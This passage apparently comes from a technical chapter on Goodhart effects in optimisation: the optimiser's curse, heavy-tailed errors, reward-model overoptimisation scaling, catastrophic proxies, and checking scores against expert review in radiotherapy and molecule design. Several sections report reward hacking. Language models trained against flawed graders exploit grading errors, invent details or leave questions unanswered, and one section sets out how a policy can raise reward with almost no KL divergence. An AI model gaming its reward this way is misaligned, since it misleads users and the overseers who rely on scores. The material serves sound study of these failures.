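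The table supports the claim that GPT-4o-mini is a worse grader than the panel, but not the same claim about GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. The whole panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new points from GPT-OSS-120B, and it may have been wrong in some of those rejections.

Yang, Guo and colleagues report no comparison between Sonnet and human graders. They argue that a constant bias would make a grader too strict or too generous throughout, and so could not make a score rise and then fall. This is a good argument against a constant bias, but Sonnet's bias might change as the answers change. For example, if it penalised the repetitive templates that appear late in training too heavily, the score could fall by more than the quality did.

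Wang and colleagues used five human judges, all of them authors of the paper. The judges labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from, and pairs of judges gave the same label 85% of the time on average. The labels recorded how clearly each answer showed the added bias, which is much easier to judge than the quality of its medical advice.

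## Why harder optimisation makes small errors matter more

As a grader, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical rubric items. That is probably good enough for comparing a few ordinary answers, but a model trained against this grader earned a growing share of its points from the grader's mistakes. Training searches through far more answers than a person would compare, so it has more chances to find ones the grader scores too highly.

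### High scores contain lucky errors

Let an option's *true value* $V$ be the number that would exactly represent people's judgment of it. The encoded score is $S = V + E$, where $E$ is the error. Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An option picked at random then has an expected error of 0.

Suppose an optimiser scores 1,000 random options and chooses the highest. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since $V$ and $E$ have the same distribution, the chosen option's expected true value and expected error are each half of this, or about 2.3.

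| Options searched | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | Highest true value among the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The average error of the chosen option grows from 1.1 to 3.4, although the function is no less accurate, because a larger search is more likely to include options that the function greatly overestimates. But the true value of the chosen option also rises, and searching a million options with this flawed function gives a better result than searching a thousand with a perfect one.

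If the variances differ, the expected true value of an option with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

When the errors have half the standard deviation of the true values, 80% of a high score reflects true value, but only 20% does when they have twice the standard deviation. In both cases, a higher score means a higher expected true value.

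### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts run into this effect whenever they rank projects by estimated value and choose the top one. Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They argued that analysts did not understand it well, and that it may be one reason managers distrust analysts' results.

The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three projects all have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the project chosen for having the highest estimate will fall short of it by 0.85 on average.

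A good choice can still disappoint. All three projects are equally good here, so the only harm the errors do is to create a false expectation. If the true values are far apart, the errors rarely change which project is chosen, and the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures for this second case because of a mistake in their simulation, but the pattern was the same.

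They recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what the analyst knew beforehand. In the example with 1,000 options, this means halving every score. The adjustment removes the disappointment on average, but the same option still has the highest score because halving doesn't change the order.

The adjustment can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose ambulance plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, while plan B scores 2.5 with an error variance of only 0.25 because its score is based on better traffic data. If true values have a variance of 1, A's adjusted score is 1.5 and B's is 2.0. An optimiser using the raw scores would pick A, and over a large search it would favour the plans the analyst knows least about.

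### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely much larger than their typical size. In the first example, a score of 10 is most likely the sum of a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two fairly large numbers are much more likely than a single huge one.

Now suppose that large errors are more common. One error in 200 is above 10, one in 20,000 is above 100, and the chance keeps falling by a factor of 100 each time the size grows tenfold. A score of 10 now most likely combines an ordinary true value with an error of about 10. If an optimiser searches 1,000 options, the winning score is typically around 27, but the expected true value is only about 0.1. With a million options, the winning score is typically around 850, but the expected true value is less than 0.01, which is hardly better than that of a random option.

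Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of an error above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve $e^{-tx}$, however small the positive number $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when an optimiser picks from all the options above some score and the threshold keeps rising. They proved that the expected true value falls back to its ordinary average under these conditions:

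- the error is independent of the true value;
- the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, so that a large sum of two errors almost always comes from a single extreme one;
- extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

Harder optimisation raises the expected true value without limit if true values have no upper limit, the error is independent of them, and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal error's does.

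Kwa and colleagues also studied a common safeguard in the training of language models. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which they measure with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $x$, and $P(x)$ is the trained model's probability. The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically.

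With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a much higher reward with almost no divergence from the starting model. Suppose it behaves like the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives answers with errors above 10,000, which the starting model would produce once in 200 million attempts. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.01. With the normal errors of the first example, a divergence that small could raise the average score by at most about 0.2. The penalty therefore does little to prevent this exploitation, and the answers are on average no better than the starting model's.

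This result shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two real reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The scores for answers from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. They also used an algorithm to search for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. The evidence points to light tails, but it comes from only two fairly small models, and a light-tailed score does not strictly guarantee a light-tailed error.

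A score with an upper limit can't have heavy-tailed errors on the high side. Rubric scores have such a limit, and so do weighted sums of curves whose values range from 0 to 1. Dantzig's measure of fullness had no upper limit, so the error from one wrong entry for vinegar could grow with every gallon.

The effect of extreme optimisation depends on how the error relates to the goal, as well as on the tail of the error's distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail can determine whether such optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* then dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes this happen faster.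 A light tail is therefore reassuring only if the largest errors don't tend to occur in the worst options.

### When errors grow outside the familiar range

The encoded function is often less accurate for unusual options, because people can only judge the examples they see, and the function has to extend their judgments to everything else.

Suppose readers like detailed answers, but only up to a point. Let $x$ be an answer's level of detail, which follows a standard normal distribution among ordinary answers. An answer's true value equals $x$ up to $x = 2$, then falls by one point for each further unit of detail. Only about 2% of ordinary answers are more detailed than this, so a reward model trained on ordinary answers might learn that more detail is always better and score every answer at $x$, which is correct for the other 98%.

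| Answers searched | Score of the chosen answer | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | −0.9 |

The highest-scoring of 100 answers is very good, but the highest-scoring of a million is worse than an ordinary answer. No single error is enormous, but the errors do harm because they always favour more detail and keep growing as the search moves in that direction. Omitted criteria can have a similar effect, because the harm from neglecting them grows as the search takes more resources from them.

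### The scaling curves of 2022

Researchers had often seen quality rise and then fall during training, but measuring the effect precisely would have required a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

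They used two kinds of optimiser. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

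The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the optimiser, the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. The $\alpha$ term describes the initial improvement, and the $\beta$ term describes how the curve later bends down. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting level at $d = 5$, or about 200 billion answers.

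Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Optimising a larger language model against the same reward model did not make the problem noticeably worse.

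Independent normal errors can't explain a falling curve, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues therefore think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those they trained the reward models on. They also warn that the gold model is not a person. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from the larger gold model, and leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

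### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The rubric-based training of Yang, Guo and colleagues also produced a rise and then a fall.

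Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people make $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the average improvement can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

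where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on $M$ follows from a simple argument. The comparisons say nothing about answers that do not appear in them, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. Even a perfect learner could therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among those $2M$ draws.

According to this formula, once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help unless people provide more comparisons. Even then, the limit rises very slowly. If every answer were relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by less than 40%.

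Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. One based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so these data barely distinguish the two, but the square-root curve fitted significantly better for the larger models. The gold standard was again a model, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a system to write new ones.

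Their theory limits how much true value can rise, but it doesn't predict that true value will fall. The scores in their construction already equal the expected true value given the comparisons, much like Smith and Winkler's adjusted estimates. A fall therefore requires a reward model that uses its data poorly, for example by extending a trend too far.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models from two families against small reward models, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. The gold score levelled off rather than clearly falling, and dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score, depending on the pairing, had no matching gain in the gold score. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Independent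 normal errors would have kept it constant, so the errors must have become more harmful as training went on.

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. This is plausible, because Gao and colleagues had mostly trained without one and found that adding it had much the same effect as stopping early. But there is little direct evidence. In one exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of falls in the main runs.

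A flat average can also hide serious changes. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the systems trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The other favoured answers that explained how to look things up, and the systems trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in robots, where the overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common.

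The shape of the curve therefore depends on the errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The 2022 curve is a common pattern, but not every proxy follows it.

### A single misjudged state

So far, the errors have followed some distribution, but Cross and colleagues ask what can go wrong when we know only that errors are rare. In their model, the function $f$ represents people's values, and $g$ is the proxy that an AI agent optimises. The more powerful the agent, the more likely it is to bring about the states where $g$ is highest. They call $g$ *catastrophic* if increasing the agent's power eventually drives the expected value of $f$ to its minimum, whatever the starting point and whichever optimiser the agent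 uses.

In the finite version, there are $|X|$ possible states, and both functions give each one a value from 0 to 1. The researchers who train the agent can guarantee only that $g$ differs from $f$ on at most a share $\beta$ of the states. If people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

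So an error in the value of one state is enough to make a powerful optimiser choose the worst state. The proof uses a function that is correct except that it gives the worst state a value of 1, which makes that state's score the highest.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. Two trains approach a junction, and each can go straight or turn. Turning wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

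| State | People's value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, including the best one. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and a proxy that misjudged only one of them could still cause a crash. In Wuhan, misjudging one plan among 3.7 trillion would be enough.

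The threshold is higher if people consider some states perfect, because a wrongly valued crash would then only tie with them. A catastrophic proxy must therefore also undervalue every perfect state. If people use at least three different values and $m$ states are perfect, such a proxy exists if and only if $\beta$ is at least $(m + 1)/|X|$. For example, if a quarter of all states are perfect, a proxy can be wrong about up to a quarter of all states without making the worst outcome certain.

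In the continuous version, each state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of objects. Small changes in the state can't make either function jump, and both functions reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers test the proxy on random states and guarantee that the chance of it being wrong by more than $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above 0, however small.

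The construction adds a thin spike to the correct function at the worst state, raising the proxy to 1 there, and makes some small adjustments elsewhere. The spike can be as thin as needed to pass the test. If it covered a millionth of the states, 10,000 random checks would have only a 1% chance of hitting it.

### How likely such a proxy is

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that elicitation or training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say their own spiked function is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. They note that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare. But what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions, so this tendency alone isn't enough to estimate a probability.

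How widely an error spreads depends on the form of the function. A weighted sum of value curves can't have a spike at a single ambulance plan. To raise that plan's score, the analyst would have to raise a curve at the plan's response time or cost, and every other plan at that level would gain too. Errors in such a function therefore tend to affect many plans at once. A reward model with billions of parameters is much more flexible, and researchers have found that many kinds of neural networks make absurd mistakes on slightly altered inputs.

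The optimiser must also find the spike. If the spike covers a millionth of all options, picking the best of 1,000 random options has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. A search that follows the gradient will miss it unless it starts very close by. But a method that guarantees the highest-scoring option will always find it. The theorems describe this last case, where search is unlimited. Real optimisers may be far from it, though on a small enough problem they may already have reached it.

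*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) gives conditions under which a catastrophe is the expected result, rather than just a possible one. It compares two agents. One acts without any knowledge of its surroundings or of what people want, such as a coding agent that makes random changes to the software of an electricity grid. It will probably achieve nothing, because even a harmful change takes some skill. The other understands its surroundings perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to people's wishes. The model assumes that the second agent does far worse, and counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two agents' results.

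The argument depends heavily on this assumption. It is plausible for an agent that could rearrange most of the world, since very few arrangements suit people, but much less so for a program that can only choose which six hospitals in Wuhan get ambulance stations, because even its worst plan adds six stations.

### Proxies that can never mislead

If raising a proxy's expected score could never lower the expected true value, nobody would need to know how hard the optimiser will search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls such a proxy *unhackable*. Unhackable proxies are extremely rare when an agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it or the true value is constant across all the agent's possible ways of acting, or if both rank those ways of acting in the same order.

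Hazelrigg's test, that an objective needs only to rank the options correctly, is sufficient for choosing one option with certainty but not for comparing gambles. Suppose three options have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. An agent that picks the third option 45% of the time and the first otherwise has an expected proxy score of 0.9 and an expected true value of 1.35. If it switches to always picking the second, its proxy score rises to 1 but its true value falls to 1.

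The same example shows how strict the definition is. An agent that maximises this proxy will always pick the third option, which is the best one, so the proxy can mislead the agent only partway through the search. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable pairs always exist if the agent has only a finite set of ways to act, or never acts at random.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what people usually worry about. It requires a proxy to be correlated with the true value under ordinary behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to a lower true value than ordinary behaviour does. By this definition, the proxy with scores of 0, 1 and 2 isn't hackable, but the railway proxy is, provided that it is correlated with the true value under the agent's ordinary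 behaviour and that this behaviour does better than crashing.

### Harmless errors and serious ones

An error that adds the same amount to every option's score is harmless because it doesn't change how the options rank. If the ambulance managers' function scores every plan 0.05 too high, the optimiser still picks the right one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the same example for reward models.

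Overrating a bad option is usually much worse than underrating a good one, although a measure of average accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. If the function wrongly gives one excellent plan a score of 0, the managers get the next best plan, which may be almost as good. If it wrongly gives one terrible plan a score of 1, they get the terrible plan.

Errors also matter more when the search can earn a higher score by making them larger. The models of Wang, Du and colleagues often agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models neither penalised nor rewarded this, and training hardly changed how often it happened. But invented details became more common under the reward model that scored them highly. For the ambulance service, random errors in the travel times on individual roads would mostly cause disappointment. A formula that underestimates travel times by more as distance increases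 would be worse, because the optimiser could raise the score by placing stations further apart.

A committee that looks at five plans is unlikely to come across a rare error in the objective, but an optimiser that searches trillions is much more likely to find one. This is why some researchers, including Cross and colleagues, suggest agents that choose at random among good options instead of always taking the top one.

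Finally, the damage depends on what the optimiser can choose. If the railway's signals physically prevented both trains from turning, the proxy's mistake about the crash would make no difference, and the agent would send both trains straight ahead.

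## Checking the function against people's judgments of optimised solutions

Before the ambulance managers rely on their encoded function, they should check that it agrees with their judgment. The simplest check is to rank some existing plans by hand and compare their ranking with the function's. This catches gross mistakes, such as a cost curve that slopes the wrong way, but it doesn't test the function on the plans the optimiser will choose from.

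### Why agreement on ordinary options is weak evidence

The reward model in the earlier example always scores more detailed answers higher, although readers like detail only up to a point. Among ordinary answers, its scores correlate with the true values at about 0.99, so it would pass almost any test on such answers. But the highest-scoring of a million answers is worse than an ordinary one.

*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, describes the same pattern. As optimisation continues, an automatic evaluator's scores can rise while the images become over-stylised or develop visual flaws.

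A useful test therefore has to include options the optimiser produced. The optimiser should also search as hard in the test as it will in use. In the example, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is very good, so reviewers who saw only the results of a short search would find nothing wrong.

### Twelve patients and ten oncologists

In *Multi-modality optimisation in radiotherapy treatment planning using composite objective values*, Petersson, Nilsson and colleagues (2015) tested an optimiser's score on plans the optimiser had made. They wanted to know whether the score could identify patients who need a hospital's more advanced equipment, so that doctors wouldn't have to compare every plan by hand.

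They chose 12 patient cases, three each with tumours in the head and neck, brain, abdomen and pelvis. For each case they made one excellent reference plan, and software then imitated it with three simpler techniques:

- *arc therapy*, in which the machine radiates while it moves around the patient;
- *intensity-modulated therapy*, which here used seven fixed directions and varied the strength of the radiation across each beam;
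- *conformal therapy*, which here used seven beams shaped to fit the tumour.

The score measured how far each plan's dose-volume histogram fell short of the reference plan's, so lower was better. For each slice of a region's volume, the penalty was

$$(V_{\text{high}} - V_{\text{low}}) \times (d - d_{\text{ref}})^2$$

where the first bracket is the slice's share of the region, $d$ is its dose and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference dose. For healthy organs, only doses above the reference counted.

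Ten experienced oncologists then compared the arc plan side by side with each of the other two. They could see the histograms and the dose in every slice of the patient's scan. They graded the other plan from A (considerably better than the arc plan) to E (considerably worse).

The scores mostly matched the oncologists' preferences. Across the 12 cases, Petersson and colleagues compared the gap between two plans' scores, on a logarithmic scale, with the number of oncologists who preferred the arc plan. The correlation was 0.76 for conformal plans and 0.74 for intensity-modulated ones. They concluded that the score is useful for choosing between techniques.

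But all ten oncologists pointed out hot spots in two of the pelvic cases, which made some of the plans clinically unacceptable. The hot spots barely changed the score because the formula multiplies the square of the excess dose by the fraction of the region that receives it. If 0.5% of a region gets 8 Gy too much, the penalty is 0.005 × 8², or 0.32, the same as if half the region gets 0.8 Gy too much. The first error might harm the patient, while a doctor might not mind the second.

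### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation measures agreement across all the cases, so a function can score well on it while badly misjudging a few. The other 11 cases don't help the patient who gets the plan with the hot spot. The oncologists' most useful finding was therefore the reason for the disagreement in those two cases, because it showed what was missing from the score, which nobody could have worked out from a correlation of 0.76.

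The correlation is also imprecise, because with only 12 cases, a measured value of 0.76 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Using ten oncologists makes the verdict on each case more reliable, but the sample is still 12 cases.

The oncologists also graded each plan only relative to another, so two equally bad plans would get the same grade as two equally good ones. In one of the two pelvic cases, all three techniques produced hot spots, and six of the ten oncologists graded the intensity-modulated plan as equivalent to the arc plan. Reviewers should say whether each solution is acceptable, as well as which they prefer.

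Petersson and colleagues also report, as a preliminary result, that when the reference plan was too far from what a technique could achieve, the optimiser made different trade-offs than an oncologist would. The resulting plan could look good on the histogram and still be far from acceptable.

### Plans that met every aim and still needed changes

*End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface* (Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2026) compared scores with doctors' verdicts in *brachytherapy*, a treatment that places radioactive sources inside or next to a tumour. The study tested software that directly optimises the dose aims in an official protocol for cervical cancer. In earlier work, optimising these aims alone gave unacceptable plans because the dose was badly distributed within the body. The developers therefore added further aims, which they adjusted with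 clinical teams until the plans were acceptable.

An oncologist, a physicist and a technologist used the improved software to make new plans for ten past patients. The software produced a set of plans for each patient, and the team chose one and could adjust it by hand. In nine cases the software's plan met every aim in the protocol. In four of those nine, the plan doctors had used missed at least one aim.

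In three cases, however, the team thought a plan needed adjusting even though it met every protocol aim. Their reasons included too little dose at the lower end of the target and too much of the dose coming from needles instead of the main applicator.

At least five weeks later, four oncologists compared the new plans with the old ones without knowing which was which. The new plan met the protocol's aims for covering the tumour and sparing healthy organs clearly better for five patients and at least as well for the other five. The oncologists preferred the new plan for eight patients and the old plan for two. They considered the difference clinically relevant for four of the eight and neither of the two.

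The comparison is good evidence for the software as its users would work with it, but weaker evidence for the encoded function, because people had already picked each plan and sometimes adjusted it. The faults they removed in doing so are as informative as the final judgments.

Some disagreements arise because the function lacks information about the patient. In four of the ten cases, such information, including how much tumour remained, affected the team's choice of plan. *Bridging Access Gaps in Radiotherapy* (2026) similarly says that scorecards, which rate a plan with a single number, don't reflect an individual patient's goals. Those goals may require a doctor to depart from the standard limits. Changing the weights won't fix this, so either the function needs the missing information or a person has to make the final choice.

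### A dispute over molecule design

People can't review every option, so researchers sometimes check the encoded function against the scores of a *control function*. This is a second encoded function that the optimiser doesn't use.

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) uses control functions to study programs that design drug molecules. These programs search for molecules that a predictive model scores highly, for example because the model predicts that they will be active against a particular protein. The researchers used three small sets of molecules whose activity was already recorded, each set for a different protein. They split each set in half and trained three models.

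| Model | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation model | First half | The search maximises its score |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Shows whether a high score depends on chance details of the model |
| Data control | Second half | Shows whether a high score depends on which molecules were in the training data |

Each model was a *random forest*, a large group of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. A molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. All three models were supposed to predict the same thing about equally well, so a molecule that really looked active should have scored highly on all of them.

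With three search methods, the optimisation score kept rising while both control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the model it was optimising, and suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argued that this comparison lacked a baseline, because nobody had checked whether the three models agreed about ordinary molecules with high scores. Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training, and added close chemical relatives of the molecules set aside to get smoother estimates.

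The models already disagreed on this held-out set. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data-control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimisation model but below 0.2 on the data control. No search had produced these molecules. Selecting the highest scores is enough to cause such a gap, as in the optimiser's curse.

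Langevin and colleagues then estimated the control scores to expect at each stage of the search, given the optimisation scores at that stage and the gaps in the held-out set. The actual control scores never fell below the expected range, so the original disagreement between the models could account for the whole effect.

Finally, they built two tasks on which the models' predictions did agree for held-out molecules. One used new data, split so that the two halves contained similar molecules. The other reused one of the original datasets, with more trees in each forest and at least three molecules in each final branch, which makes the trees less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. When they ran the same three search methods on these tasks, the optimisation and control scores stayed close together.

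### What a control score can still show

Langevin and colleagues make a strong case that the predictive models were at fault. The datasets had between 667 and 842 molecules, and one had only 40 active molecules, so models trained on different halves of the data could easily learn different patterns. But their new tasks don't show that the search is harmless. They also started each search from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large database, so the better models may not be the only reason for the improvement. The expected ranges also depend on having held-out molecules with similar scores. For EGFR, none scored above about 0.6, so the held-out set can't show what to expect if a search goes higher. Langevin and colleagues accept that search methods may still exploit biases.

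For someone who wants a drug, both explanations mean that the top scores are too high, but the remedies differ. If the models already disagree about ordinary molecules, the first step is to improve the data or the models. If they agree at first and diverge only during the search, the search has gone too far.

An analyst should therefore measure the gap between the two functions on ordinary options before starting the search. If the gap later grows by more than this baseline predicts, the optimiser has probably found errors in only one function. If both scores rise together, the improvement doesn't depend on one random seed or one half of the data. The improvement may still be false, since both models learned from the same kind of data and can share its errors. Yan and Cheng similarly warn about judging images with an evaluator closely related to the one used in training.

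Holding back half the data for a control function leaves less for the function that guides the search, which could make that function noticeably worse when there are only a few dozen active molecules.

### Predicted activity and chemists' judgment

Both control models in this dispute only predicted whether a molecule was active, and a laboratory test is needed to settle that. Iktos' *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) states that molecules from such searches often prove inactive once chemists make and test them. The company blames this mostly on over-optimised predictions, which is closer to Renz's view than to Langevin's.

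Activity is also different from a chemist's judgment of a molecule, which considers whether it can be made, whether it is stable and whether it might react with the wrong things in the body. In Langevin and colleagues' new tasks, where the control scores kept pace with the optimised score, one search method still produced molecules with repeated rings and long chains that chemists would not expect in a drug. Langevin and colleagues regard the lagging control scores and the poor chemistry as largely separate problems.

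A control function can only test the quantity it predicts, so a second model of activity, however accurate, can't show that the first one leaves out stability. If the encoded function is meant to reproduce the chemists' judgment, chemists have to look at the optimised molecules.

### Blind review of the highest-scoring solutions

The most direct check is to show people the solutions that the optimiser likes best:

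1. Fix the function, then run the optimiser at full strength on problems that nobody used to build the function.
2. Take the highest-scoring solution to each problem. Mix these with solutions that people made and a few that contain known faults.
3. Remove the scores and anything that shows where each solution came from.
4. Ask reviewers whether they would accept each solution, and why not if they wouldn't.
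5. Only then ask them to compare solutions to the same problem.

The known faults show how much the reviewers notice. If they miss many of them, a clean result for the other solutions means little.

The analyst should define "accept" before the review begins. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), three clinicians approved manual plans for treatment in 55 of 60 reviews, but on a separate scale they labelled the manual plans "unacceptable" in 12 of 60. The rejection rate for manual plans was therefore 8% or 20%, depending on the question. The automatic plans received 58 approvals and 4 "unacceptable" labels.

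Reviewers should also look beyond the written criteria. One oncologist who reviewed 20 automatic plans for *Semi‐automated hippocampal avoidance whole‐brain radiotherapy planning* (2025) found all of them acceptable, but gave one only 3 out of 5 because a dose exceeded its goal by 2.5%. A reviewer who mainly checks the list of goals repeats the optimiser's work. The rating scale in *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (2026) makes this kind of review likely, because four of its five grades depend only on dose limits and differences in dose. A plan that met every limit could not get the failing grade, however odd it looked.

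In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists who didn't know which plans were automatic first checked each plan against the protocol. They then independently judged things the protocol doesn't define, such as the overall shape of the dose. Only this second step can reveal a missing criterion.

### How many reviews are enough

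Suppose reviewers would reject a share $p$ of the optimiser's top solutions. If the reviews are independent, the chance of seeing no rejections in $n$ reviews is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rejection rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 reviews this gives 4.9%, so a function can pass all 60 and still produce an unacceptable solution about one time in 20. Three divided by the number of reviews is a quick approximation.

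| Independent reviews with no rejections | Rejection rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One rejection in 60 reviews raises the limit to about 8%, and two raise it to about 10%. The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every bad solution. If they caught only 80% of the known faults, the true rate could be as high as about 6% even with no rejections in 60 reviews.

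Reviews count as independent only if each one concerns a different problem. The prostate study's 60 reviews of automatic plans came from three clinicians judging plans for the same 20 patients. If all three would recognise the same hidden faults, they would all accept or all reject each plan. In this worst case, the 60 reviews provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and a rejection rate of 14% would still be possible even if no plan were rejected. Adding reviewers helps to show whether people agree, but narrowing the estimate of how often the function fails requires more problems.

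Whether 5% is good enough depends on how the function will be used. If a doctor checks every plan before treatment, one bad plan in 20 wastes some time. A developer who trains a language model against a reward model can't check millions of answers, and may need a far lower rate. The ambulance managers will use their function for only one decision, so they don't need to estimate a rate. They can instead examine the highest-scoring plan and the plans that score nearly as well.

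### A second function from separate judgments

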